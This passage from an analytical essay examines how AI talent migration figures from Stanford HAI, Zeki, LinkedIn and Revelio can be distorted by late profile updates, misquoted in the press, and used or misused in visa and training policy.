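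Stanford HAI also finds that movement has slowed nearly everywhere, and suggests that talent is increasingly staying put. Late recording of moves would produce the same pattern, because it pulls every recent flow towards zero. The report describes India as changing from an exporter of talent into an importer, although India's net flow in 2025 was still the most negative of all. It notes that the American and Indian series nearly mirror each other. If Indian engineers' moves to the United States are recorded late, the same missing moves explain both India's recovery and part of America's decline.

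The delay could also work in the other direction. If people who go home are slower to update their profiles than people who arrive for a new job, the true net flow is lower than 26. Because net flow is a small difference between two larger numbers, a modest error in either one can change it substantially. If the data showed 210 arrivals and 184 departures each month but missed a tenth of the true arrivals, the true net flow would be 49, nearly double the published 26.

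Visa records would avoid this problem, because officials log a person's entry when it happens. An analyst could compare trends in new American work visas for computing occupations and in Zeki's arrivals over the same months. The totals would differ, since no American visa category singles out AI researchers and citizens returning from abroad don't need a visa. But if visas fell by 10% and the platform's arrivals fell by 60%, late recording would be the most likely explanation.

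Two other sources each bear on part of the claim. Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up of Chinese-trained researchers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) is independent of Zeki. It found 87% retention, close to the long-run stay rate of around 90% that the article gives for Chinese students who come for doctorates. This is good evidence against a mass departure of that group up to 2025. But nobody in the sample arrived after 2019, so it can't show whether arrivals have collapsed. Revelio's data on technology workers, reported by Science Business, show a steep fall in moves from Europe to the United States. The direction matches Zeki's, but Revelio's data also come from profiles, so they may have the same delay.

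Taken together, the evidence makes a real slowdown since 2022 likely, but its size is too uncertain to justify a figure as precise as 89%.

### From the chart to the immigration debate

The claim changed as it passed from one publication to the next. The chart covers "top AI authors and inventors". The chapter's highlight calls them "AI researchers and developers", and Lynch's summary for Stanford HAI calls them "AI scholars", which suggests academics, although the data include people in companies.

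Fortune (2026) repeated the 89% and reported that the decline was "accelerating 80% in the past year alone". That would mean the decline had become 80% faster, but in the report, 80% was the fall in the number itself. The Next Web (2026) attributed 80% of the total decline to the last year. On the net-flow reading, that year accounted for about half, since the figure fell from 236 to 130 over seven years and from 130 to 26 in the last one.

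Fortune also suggested that China's growing strength in AI may be contributing to the slowdown. That may be true, but Zeki's data are poor evidence for it. They exclude talent in China, so they can't show how many researchers who would once have gone to California stayed in Beijing.

In arguments about immigration, someone who wants more visas can cite an 89% drop, while someone who thinks the system already works can cite BCG's net inflow of 32,000 or the fact that more people still arrive than leave. All three statements can be true at once, so a legislator who hears only one would need to know its unit, period and group before drawing any conclusion about visas.

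### India's third place and Europe's narrow lead

Indian newspapers welcomed the 2025 Vibrancy Tool ranking. NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* attributed the result partly to a strong talent base. India scored 21.59, behind the United States at 78.60 and China at 36.95. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US and China* puts South Korea fourth at 17.24, which is 4.35 points behind India.

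India's lead is fairly solid. Under the previous release's weights, India would have to lose 26 points out of 100 on every LinkedIn and GitHub indicator to fall behind South Korea. The new Talent group may give platform data more weight, so the test is worth repeating with the current weights before relying on the result. The phrase "talent base" needs more care, because LinkedIn warns that its Indian figures may be incomplete and because the ranking uses totals, which favor populous countries. India has many times South Korea's population, so it could have a larger talent base but a much lower density of AI workers.

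Outlook Business also described the tool as having 42 indicators in eight areas, which was true of the previous version. A reader who looked up the published weights for those indicators would be checking the previous version's weights.

Israel's LinkedIn ranking could lead to the opposite mistake. Its concentration of 2.10% is the highest published, and a headline could easily misreport that as "the most AI talent in the world". Concentration is a share of LinkedIn members, so it indicates little about totals, and Israel has only 5,190 authors and inventors in Zeki's data, about a tenth of India's number. A small country with a high concentration may have trouble finding enough work for its specialists at home, while a large one with a high total may have trouble finding a specialist in most of its cities, so the two may need quite different policies.

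Europeans often argue about whether talent is leaving for the United States. Science Business reports that, in Revelio's data, slightly more technology workers now move from the United States to Europe than the other way. The difference is so small that its direction is uncertain. If the data recorded 5,100 moves to Europe and 5,000 to the United States, and people who moved to Europe were just 3% more likely to have updated their profiles, then more people would actually have moved to the United States. The steep fall in moves from Europe is a much more reliable finding than Europe's net gain.

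The European findings that matter most for policy may be those about how talent is distributed. Interface reports that Germany is closing in on the United Kingdom for advanced AI talent, and that the Netherlands has the most AI researchers and engineers per inhabitant in the EU. A Commission official allocating research money might use the second finding to favour either Dutch universities or countries with less AI talent, so the decision depends more on the programme's aim than on the count.

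### Influence and citation

The 2025 edition of the AI Index reports that policymakers and government agencies around the world have used it, and Stanford HAI said at launch that policymakers could use the Vibrancy Tool to guide decisions. Neither statement identifies a law, budget or visa rule that came out differently because of a talent figure.

A citation is weak evidence of influence, because officials often look for a number after they have chosen a policy. To document influence, a researcher would need to show that the figure reached officials before they decided, and that a different figure would probably have changed the outcome. Impact assessments and internal briefings can help establish the timing. The effect on the outcome is easiest to show where a rule has a threshold. For example, if a visa route opens for any occupation with a measured shortage of more than 10,000 workers,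 an error in the count can by itself decide whether the route opens.

Australia comes closer to a documented case. The government's skills agency found AI engineers in job market data before the statistical office proposed a code for them, but the office may have had other reasons for proposing it, and its consultation was open to comments from anyone. If the job market data did influence the decision, they were used sensibly, because the office only needed to know that the job existed in reasonable numbers. An error of 30% in the count would not have changed the decision.

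Governments can also come to treat a high ranking as a goal. Fattorini and colleagues suggest that countries in the middle of the ranking, where scores are close together, can improve their position through active policies. Some policies would raise a country's rank without adding any talent. A campaign that persuaded engineers to list AI skills on LinkedIn would raise the country's skill penetration, and GitHub competitions for students would raise its number of AI projects. A ministry judged by the country's rank would have some reason to prefer these policies to funding doctorates, which take years to affect any of the data.

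### Whether imperfect data are better than none

The best argument for using platform data is that policymakers must sometimes act before official statistics are available. The United States will have no AI occupation code before 2028, so an official setting visa numbers in 2027 will need another source. A figure with a known bias can still be better than a guess, and it can show where better measurement is needed. For example, a fall in net migration from 325 people a month to 26 is a good reason to check visa records and survey laboratories, even if delays in the data turn out to account for half of the last year's drop.

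The defence is weakest for the newest flows, which are useful mainly because they are timely but are also the least complete part of the data. A publisher could reduce the problem by republishing the figures for the same months a year later, so that readers can see how much they usually change. If the net flow for a typical year doubled between releases, readers would know to treat the first figure as a minimum.

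Governments also usually have alternatives to platform data. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up 100 people by hand and got an estimate with a margin of error of about 7 points. A survey of 2,000 software workers could measure how many AI workers a platform misses. Either method costs little compared with a national talent programme, and a government can complete it while it designs the programme.

Whether the existing data are good enough depends on the decision. Suppose a government would fund 5,000 extra training places if the country were short of at least 10,000 AI workers. If the estimated shortage is between 20,000 and 35,000, the government can fund the places without a more precise estimate, even though the top of the range is 75% higher than the bottom. If the estimate is between 8,000 and 14,000, the shortage could be above or below the threshold, so the government should pay for a better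 count or start with a smaller programme that it can expand later. The consequences of a mistake also matter. Unnecessary training places still give people useful skills, whereas a visa limit based on an undercount could permanently drive researchers to another country.
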